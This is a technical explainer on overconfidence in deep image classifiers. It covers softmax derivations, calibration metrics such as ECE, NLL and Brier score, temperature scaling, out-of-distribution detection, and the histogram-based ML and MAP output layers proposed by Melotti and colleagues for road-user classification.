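# Replacing the softmax output of deep classifiers with probabilistic layers to reduce overconfidence

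## How a classifier produces confidence and how overconfidence is measured

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most deep classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw class scores into numbers between zero and one that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, but the number for the chosen class is often too high. For example, a network may give its chosen class 0.98 when such choices are right only 80% of the time. This overconfidence matters when a car uses the number to decide whether to brake, or a hospital uses it to decide which scans a doctor should check.

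Several research groups have therefore proposed other output layers. Some compare a new score with stored scores from each class, or model the spread of each class directly. Others treat the last layer's weights or the class probabilities as uncertain. Judging these layers requires knowing what an ordinary softmax network computes and what counts as overconfidence.

### From an image to three probabilities

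Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, worked with networks that sort road users into pedestrians, cars and cyclists. Take a cropped camera image of a person at a kerb. All of the network except its final layer, the backbone, turns the pixels into a feature vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The head, meaning the final layer or layers, turns that list into class probabilities. In the ordinary case the head multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights, which gives one raw score per class, the logit, and then applies the softmax:

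$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for car and 2 for cyclist. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. The classifier picks pedestrian, and its confidence is the largest class probability, 0.844.

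The formula depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −8 would give the same three probabilities, so the formula discards anything the overall level of the logits might reveal about an unusual image. The exponential also magnifies the differences. Doubling the three logits to 8, 2 and 4 keeps their order but raises the confidence from 0.844 to 0.980.

### Maximum likelihood and MAP, for weights

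Training on labelled examples sets the weights, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For the image of the person at the kerb, the loss is 0.17 if the true class is pedestrian and 2.17 if it is cyclist.

Minimising this loss is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation (Berzal, 2025, *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*). If the examples are independent, the likelihood of a set of weights is the product of the probabilities that the network with those weights assigns to the true labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the sum into the cross-entropy. The weights with the lowest total loss therefore make the training labels most probable.

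Many training runs add weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It has a Bayesian reading. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, place a prior $P(w)$ on the weights, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before any data arrive, and look for the most probable weights once the data are in:

$$w^{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \Big[ \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \log P(w) \Big]$$

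MAP stands for maximum a posteriori. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero is a constant minus a multiple of the squared length of $w$, which gives the usual squared penalty on the weights. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) also gives $1/(N\beta)$ as the prior variance that corresponds to adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the mean loss over $N$ examples.

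Weight decay and the squared penalty are equivalent under plain stochastic gradient descent, but *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that they differ under momentum and under adaptive optimisers such as Adam. For networks trained in those ways, "MAP weights" is often an approximate description. Even where it is exact, MAP weights are only one setting of the weights and do not show how many other settings would have explained the data about as well.

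### The same two names, for classes

Melotti and colleagues call their replacements for the softmax the "ML layer" and the "MAP layer". The terms ML and MAP referred above to choosing weights, but these layers choose among classes, given the logits of one new image, after training has fixed the weights. Training a network with weight decay therefore gives it (roughly) MAP weights but not a MAP layer, and a MAP layer can be added to a network trained without weight decay.

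The choice among classes rests on Bayes' rule. For observed scores $x$ and classes $c_1, \dots, c_K$,

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c_i)\,P(c_i)}{\sum_{j} P(x \mid c_j)\,P(c_j)}$$

The prior $P(c_i)$ is the probability of the class before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood $P(x \mid c_i)$ measures how common scores like $x$ are among examples of that class. The posterior $P(c_i \mid x)$ combines the two. Maximum likelihood selects the class with the largest likelihood, which amounts to assuming equal priors, and maximum a posteriori (MAP) selects the class with the largest posterior.

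The two can disagree. Suppose the scores of a new image have likelihood 0.30 among pedestrians, 0.06 among cars and 0.20 among cyclists. With equal priors the posterior is 0.536 for pedestrian, 0.357 for cyclist and 0.107 for car. But road scenes are full of cars. From KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, Melotti and colleagues took 18,103 cars, 2,827 pedestrians and 1,025 cyclists for training. With those shares as priors, car leads with 0.508, ahead of pedestrian with 0.396. (Their own MAP layer does not use class shares. It multiplies each likelihood by a Gaussian term fitted to the logits, which they call the prior.)

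### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its rate of success. Given 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, write Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, one should expect 80 to be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

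If only 60 of the 100 are correct, the classifier is overconfident at that level, by 0.2.

No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly one confidence value to check this, so researchers sort predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over $M$ bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

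*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine predictions among three animals and five bins of equal width. Six predictions are correct, and only three bins contain any predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
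| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.0625) + (3/9 × 0.200), or about 0.104. In the middle bin, accuracy is higher than confidence, but the ECE counts this underconfidence the same way as overconfidence because it takes absolute values. Over all nine predictions, the mean confidence exceeds the accuracy by only 0.049.

A reliability diagram shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. It plots the accuracy of each bin against confidence, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Bars that end below the line indicate overconfidence. In Pavlovic's example, the bar for 0.8 to 1.0 would end well below the line and the bar for 0.6 to 0.8 would rise slightly above it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may reflect only a few predictions.

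The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins raises it to 0.176, with no change in the classifier. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions. Narrow bins hold so few predictions that chance dominates. Small differences in ECE between two output layers therefore deserve little weight unless they persist when the bins change.

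A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten images, seven of which show cats. Its ECE is zero, while a model that classifies all ten correctly with confidence 0.95 has a worse ECE of 0.05.

Two other measures avoid this trap because they use the whole list of probabilities for each input and compare it with the true label. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy again, averaged over test data. The Brier score is the mean squared distance from the ideal answer, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

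$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. If the model that always answers "cat" splits the remaining probability between dog and toad in their true proportions, its NLL is 0.80, compared with 0.05 for the model that is always right. For the image at the kerb, the Brier score is 0.04 if the label is pedestrian and 1.50 if it is cyclist.

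The Brier score and the NLL differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The Brier score, when summed over classes, is at most 2 for a single input, while the NLL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the true class is given a probability of zero. To prevent this, the code for *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) raises any probability below 10⁻⁸ to that value. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes their results look misleadingly good next to those from papers that don't.

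NLL and Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a classifier gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes them as rewarding both calibration and sharpness. This is a strength, but it also means that a new output layer can improve NLL by raising accuracy without improving calibration. A comparison of output layers therefore needs ECE and accuracy as well as NLL.

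### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence keeps the softmax and divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying it:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T > 0$$

Guo and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. A temperature above one makes the probabilities more even. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 2 become 2, 0.5 and 1, and the probabilities change from 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114 to 0.629, 0.140 and 0.231. As $T$ grows, every class's probability approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the confidence approaches one.

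Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class. If $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$ for any positive $T$. The exponential preserves that order, and both classes share the same denominator, so $p_a > p_b$ both before and after scaling. Temperature scaling is a demanding baseline for any replacement layer because it fits only one number and leaves accuracy unchanged.

Temperature scaling is limited by the data used to fit $T$. Those data normally resemble the training set, and Gillis and Trappenberg stress that fitting $T$ on them does not by itself make confidence reliable on other kinds of input.

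### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Melotti and colleagues were concerned about two problems with softmax scores in driving. First, a network can misclassify with high confidence an object from a class it was trained on, for example by scoring a cyclist as a pedestrian at 0.95. Second, it can encounter an object from a class absent from training. If the classes are pedestrian, car and cyclist, any label it gives a tram is wrong. For such an object, Melotti and colleagues take one third for each class as the ideal output.

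It is tempting to treat both as one problem with one cure, but the statistics are against it. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, make the point with two classes and no images at all. After $N$ observations, $s$ of them from class 1, a standard Bayesian estimate for the next observation is

$$P(\text{class 1}) = \frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimate leans towards one half. With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate is unbiased, as perfect calibration demands, but one single observation of class 1 then yields a probability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$ it yields 2/3, which is far more sensible. Where data are plentiful the lean hardly matters: 900 out of 1,000 gives 0.900 or 0.899. So a pull towards uncertainty is what one wants far from the training data, and it is a (small) calibration error close to it.

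Computing ECE on ordinary test data will not reveal a failure far from the training data, because the test set contains hardly any such inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six algorithms on synthetic data and found all of them reasonably calibrated, but none of the deep-learning algorithms gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence far from the training points. The researchers warn against generalising from these small, artificial datasets.

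Larger experiments show the same split. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix made it easier to tell the photographs from unfamiliar images of handwritten digits, but it also made confidence a poorer guide to which photographs the network had misclassified. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports more generally that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs tend to be worse at catching mistakes on familiar ones. An output layer shown to fix one of these problems may therefore not fix the other.

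For unfamiliar inputs, researchers mostly measure separation: how well confidence, or some other score, distinguishes them from familiar ones. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose four familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones 0.97, 0.70 and 0.50. The familiar image scores higher in 8 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, perfect separation 1. (The same calculation works for familiar mistakes, with correct and incorrect predictions as the two groups.)

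The AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving every confidence would not change it. Low average confidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence on its own, since the layer may have lowered its confidence on all inputs.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) is closer to how an engineer would use such a score. The engineer sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the rate is 60%, and lower is better. "Positive" here means accepted as familiar, whereas Melotti and colleagues use "false positive" for an object assigned to the wrong class. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a high FPR@95, because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap heavily at any usable threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*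 (2025) reports that even with powerful pretrained models, methods based on logits accepted well over half of the unfamiliar examples as familiar.

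## Whether the softmax itself causes overconfidence

Many proposals for new output layers start from the view that the softmax function causes overconfidence. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Object Classification using CNN ML-MAP layers*, blamed overconfidence on "the nature of the SoftMax layer". Their main evidence was a comparison of histograms, in which the logits of the training images had broad, smooth distributions while the softmax scores were concentrated near zero and one.

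Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* that the exponential favours the correct class so strongly that it dominates the weight updates, which may help accuracy but can make the network overconfident on its training data. They also trained six networks, from the early LeNet to a Vision Transformer, to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians. When shown an image of vegetation, all six assigned one of these classes a probability close to 1.

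*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) compares two photographs classified by a 56-layer image network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The network classified one correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and misclassified the other with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The logits differed much more. The logarithm of their summed exponentials, which is roughly the largest logit, was 32.49 for the correctly classified photograph and 14.08 for the misclassified one.

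### What the histograms can and cannot show

Predicted probabilities can cluster near zero and one without being wrong. Suppose the difference between two logits is spread evenly from −10 to 10. A two-class softmax only converts this difference from log-odds to a probability, but any difference beyond about 4.6 in either direction becomes a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01. As a result, 54% of the predictions fall in those two narrow ranges.

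On an easy task, even a calibrated classifier should assign most of its predictions a probability close to one. If it is right 97% of the time, its average confidence is 0.97, which it cannot reach unless most of its scores are very high. A histogram of confidence scores therefore has to be compared with the classifier's accuracy to determine whether it is overconfident.

The softmax discards only the common level of the logits. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that probabilities and centred logits (logits minus their mean) correspond one to one. The score that separated the two photographs includes the common level, so adding 10 to every logit raises the score by 10.

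A layer that uses the overall level of the logits can therefore do something that the softmax cannot, although it is unclear how far to trust that level. Akhavan Attar and colleagues interpret their score as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant. But ordinary training never fits that density to the images, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits.

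### The softmax as a consequence of Bayes' rule

The exponential also has a probabilistic derivation. Suppose the feature vectors $h$ of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the size and direction of the spread. The density of class $k$ is then

$$p(h \mid k) = C \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)\Big)$$

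with the same constant $C$ for every class. Multiplying out the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;+\; \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The first term does not depend on the class. In Bayes' rule it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and so does $C$. With prior probabilities $\pi_k$, what remains is

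$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

This is an ordinary classifier head: one set of weights and one constant per class, followed by a softmax. Under these assumptions the softmax already is a probabilistic layer, and its output is the exact posterior. If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic term no longer cancels, and Berta and colleagues show that the posterior becomes a softmax of quadratic scores. (Some heads therefore give each class its own covariance.)

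The Gaussian assumption is sufficient for the softmax to give correct class probabilities, but not necessary. Any set of non-zero class probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms, so the softmax can produce the correct probabilities, and any error in its output comes from the logits.

A case with a single feature $x$ makes this concrete. Let one class follow a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 1, the other a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and let both be equally common. The log-odds in favour of the second class are

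$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = 2x$$

The probability of the second class is 0.5 at $x = 0$, 0.881 at $x = 1$ and 0.982 at $x = 2$. On data from these two classes the classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.841.

Suppose instead that training produces log-odds of $4x$. The sign is the same for every $x$, so the predictions and accuracy don't change, but confidence at $x = 1$ rises to 0.982 and mean confidence rises to about 0.92. The model is now overconfident because its weights are wrong, even though it has the right kind of output layer. Dividing the logits by two corrects this completely.

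Even with the correct weights, the log-odds at $x = 10$ are 20, so the exact posterior is within about 2 in a billion of certainty. Yet $x = 10$ is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, and hardly any example of either class would fall there. Bayes' rule compares the two classes only with each other, and $x = 10$ is about 485 million times more likely under the nearer class, so that class gets nearly all the probability.

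The result changes if 1% of inputs belong to an "other" class spread evenly between −50 and 50. The posterior of this class is only 0.0004 at $x = 1$ but nearly 1 at $x = 10$. Bayes' rule applied only to the known classes does not produce uncertainty far from the data, so that uncertainty has to come from an addition such as this class.

### Why training makes the logits too large

A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower the usual training loss by scaling up its logits, even though this doesn't change which classes it predicts. The margin $m$ of a training example is the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' logits. The probability of the true class is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and it keeps falling as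 the margin grows without ever reaching zero.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-100. During training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its negative log-likelihood on the same test images rose, so its probability estimates got worse even as its classifications improved. A five-layer LeNet trained on the same data had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Both networks ended in a softmax, so the softmax alone cannot explain the difference in calibration. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration, and stronger weight decay improved calibration well past the point of best accuracy, although the researchers did not claim to have shown causes.

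Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measured how margins grew in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. They used a version of the loss that avoids rounding errors. After the networks had memorised the training examples, margins levelled off near 18 with weight decay and kept climbing without it. The level depends on a balance between weight decay and the optimiser's step size, and is roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the Adam optimiser from dividing by zero. The default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ gives a margin of 18.4, which corresponds to a confidence about one hundred-millionth short of 1. Such certainty is justified in arithmetic, because each sum has one right answer, but it is worrying that an optimiser setting determined it.

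Growing margins do not always harm calibration. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that they do so when confidence rises without a matching rise in correctness. Overconfidence is also not solely a result of having too many parameters, according to a mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

Changing the loss is the clearest way to test whether the softmax itself causes overconfidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and applied the softmax only after training. Squared error pulls the logits towards fixed targets. With a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the nine others, the softmax gives the true class a probability of $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23. On the training images, the networks had an accuracy near 1 but a confidence of about 0.23, as this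 calculation predicts, so the same softmax produced severe underconfidence.

Part of the argument by Melotti and colleagues still holds. Training with cross-entropy on softmax outputs and one-hot labels pushes logits apart without limit. But their layers replace the softmax only after training, when this has already happened.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move far away from the training data in almost any direction.

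The proof has three steps. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. If one moves outward from the origin along the inputs $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing, one eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there on the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, so the differences between them grow in proportion to $\alpha$. As long as no two rows of $V$ are identical, one class pulls ahead for almost every $x$, and

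$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The condition on $V$ is very weak. It would fail in a region where the logits of two classes always differed by the same amount, which seems very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent confidence from approaching 1 as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the two logits of a binary classifier differ by $0.3\alpha$. Confidence is then 0.953 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999997 at $\alpha = 50$. With a temperature of 2, it reaches the same values at $\alpha = 20$ and $\alpha = 100$.

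The same work contains a counterexample to the idea that the softmax, rather than the behaviour of the logits, is responsible. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, and every bump fades with distance. Far from the data all logits approach zero, so the softmax gives each class nearly $1/K$. With three classes, bumps of the form $e^{-d^2}$ at distance $d$, and coefficients that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every probability is within 0.01 of one third once the nearest training point is about 2.4 away. Hein and colleagues prove the general result for networks of this kind trained with cross-entropy, and they regard the softmax as the correct function for that loss.

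The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to photographs, but the researchers could still construct noise images that received high-confidence predictions.

### The defence of softmax confidence

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) found that, in published results, softmax confidence separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 75% to 99% (chance is 50%). Methods designed for this task typically scored only 1 to 5 points higher.

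"Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty" gives two reasons why softmax confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images. First, training tends to spread the classes' weight vectors evenly in different directions, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. Second, the backbone responds mainly to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Apart from the bias terms, halving the length of the feature vector halves the logits, which lowers confidence in the same way as a temperature of 2.

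On this account, simple two-dimensional plots are misleading. The obvious way to make an unfamiliar point in two dimensions is to magnify a training point, which is the case Hein and colleagues' theorem covers. An unfamiliar input to a real classifier need not be a magnified training point, as when a digit classifier is shown a photograph of a shirt.

Pearce and colleagues also tried to measure what goes wrong when softmax confidence fails. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Their score was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are even. They then made two changes:

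| Score | Mean AUROC, trained from scratch | Mean AUROC, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Entropy after dividing logits by 10 | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| Density of the feature vector | 92.6% | 100.0% |

Dividing the logits by 10 keeps the softmax scores from crowding near one, but it made no difference for the networks trained from scratch. Replacing the softmax score with a density fitted to the feature vectors gained 4.2 points. The researchers attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, meaning that the backbone had given familiar and unfamiliar images similar feature vectors. That split depends on their density estimate being good. It also varied widely, with overlap accounting for 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.5 on pictures of clothing. The pretrained network was a different model, fine-tuned on five other datasets, so the two columns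 do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

These results support using the softmax to rank inputs, but not to estimate probabilities. A network that gave every car a confidence of 0.9999 and every tram 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC but still be badly overconfident about trams. The researchers say that their results do not concern calibration, and that softmax confidence may do worse when the unfamiliar images come from a related dataset.

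*Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) likewise found the plain softmax competitive with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions with random parts of the network disabled. The softmax ran about ten times faster.

### How overconfident current classifiers are

By 2021 the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the number of pretraining images increased roughly 300-fold. The researchers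 suspected that architecture mattered most.

Some later networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer designs ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were systematically underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) also reports underconfidence in two networks that classify brain scans. Their fitted temperatures averaged 0.62, and a temperature below one raises confidence.

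| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Vision Transformer, brain scans | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, brain scans | 0.072 | 0.016 |

Underconfidence can improve calibration when the data change. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, while the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on clean images can worsen calibration on changed data. Hekler and colleagues report that temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

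Classifiers can still be extremely confident, though. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, studied how to stop outsiders from copying a classifier through its published probabilities. Median confidence was above 0.99999 for their 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.9996 for a pretrained ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), and 0.994 for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

The median confidence cannot support the claim that these classifiers are severely overconfident without the matching accuracy. About 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would lie above the median, and a calibrated classifier would make fewer than 0.05 mistakes among them on average. Even one mistake there would be suspicious, but we cannot tell from the median whether there was one.

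*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing networks pretrained on satellite images with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Corrupting the images hardly changed the satellite networks' confidence. About 14% of their predictions were highly confident, wrong and made on greatly changed inputs, roughly 2.4 times the share for the networks pretrained on photographs. Current classifiers thus range from clearly underconfident to confidently wrong, though they all use the same kind of output function. Only a test on the data in question can show where a given network falls in that range.

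### Which remedy suits which cause

If the logits are too steep, the easiest fix is to rescale them with a temperature. Training can also keep them from growing so large. *h-calibration* (2025) lists weight decay, early stopping and label smoothing among the common methods. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets become 0.91 and 0.01, and the best gap between logits is $\log 91$, about 4.5, whereas without smoothing it is infinite. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) changes the training steps so that they do not just scale up the weights. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced overconfidence. If a network is already underconfident, lowering its confidence further makes its calibration worse.

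If the linear scores are wrong because the classes have different spreads, a single temperature is not enough. The head then needs quadratic scores or a separate covariance for each class.

Unfamiliar inputs need a different remedy. When Melotti, Lu and colleagues tested an image network on objects from classes it had not been trained on, most still received extreme scores after either temperature scaling or training with label smoothing. A layer that models a density for each class can detect inputs that fit none of them, if it keeps that information when it normalises. A Bayesian last layer can keep confidence below a fixed limit on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues kept the softmax but trained the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, which made up half of each batch. This lowered confidence on both noise and unrelated photographs.

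None of these heads can correct for overlap between classes in the backbone's features. If a tram and a car produce the same feature vector, any head that receives only that vector must give them the same probabilities. In that case the backbone has to be improved, for instance through broader pretraining.

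## ML and MAP layers: class scores from stored logit distributions

The ML and MAP layers change only the last step of the classifier, in which logits become class probabilities, and leave the backbone and all trained weights unchanged. Melotti and colleagues proposed both layers in a 2020 workshop paper and applied them to object detectors in 2021. Their 2022 journal article added calibration measurements and more tests on objects from classes the networks had never seen.

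An ML layer compares each logit with the logits that training examples of the same class produced, whereas a softmax compares the logits of one image with each other. A pedestrian logit of 4 gets a high score if many training pedestrians had a pedestrian logit near 4, and a low score if few did, regardless of the other logits.

### From stored logits to scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with a softmax and the cross-entropy loss.
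2. Run the training set through the finished network and store the logits.
3. For each class, sort the stored logits into bins of equal width, and divide the count in each bin by the total. This gives one normalised histogram per class.
4. For a new image, find the bin of the pedestrian histogram that contains the image's pedestrian logit and read off its height. Do the same for the other classes. If no bin contains the logit, the height is zero.
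5. Add a small constant λ to every height, and divide each result by the sum of all of them.

Write $h_i(x_i)$ for the height that class $i$'s histogram has at the image's logit $x_i$. The ML score of class $i$ among $K$ classes is then

$$s_i^{\text{ML}} = \frac{h_i(x_i) + \lambda}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(h_j(x_j) + \lambda\big)}$$

The MAP layer needs one more ingredient, a Gaussian density $g_i$ whose mean and variance come from the same stored logits of class $i$. It multiplies each height by this density before adding λ:

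$$s_i^{\text{MAP}} = \frac{h_i(x_i)\,g_i(x_i) + \lambda}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(h_j(x_j)\,g_j(x_j) + \lambda\big)}$$

In the journal article, Melotti and colleagues put an arg max in front of both fractions, which would return only the highest-scoring class, but their pseudocode returns all the normalised scores. They used 25 bins and λ = 0.01 for the KITTI images. For Lyft Level 5, a larger driving dataset, they kept λ unchanged and raised the number of bins to 30 for depth images made from laser scans. They found these settings by trial, keeping combinations that did not worsen the classification results.

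Suppose an image has logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for car and 0 for cyclist. The pedestrian logit falls in a histogram bin that holds 12% of the training pedestrians, and the Gaussian density for pedestrians at 4 is 0.10. Hardly any real car has a car logit as low as 1, so that logit lies below the whole car histogram. The cyclist logit likewise lies below the whole cyclist histogram.

| | Pedestrian | Car | Cyclist |
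|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Histogram height | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| ML score | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Height × Gaussian | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| MAP score | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All three methods pick pedestrian, but with confidences of 0.94, 0.87 and 0.52.

The ML and MAP layers need little storage and only one pass through the network per image. For three classes and 25 bins, the ML layer stores 75 heights and their bin edges, and the MAP layer adds three means and three variances. When Melotti and colleagues ran Monte Carlo dropout for comparison in their detection paper, it took 300 passes per image.

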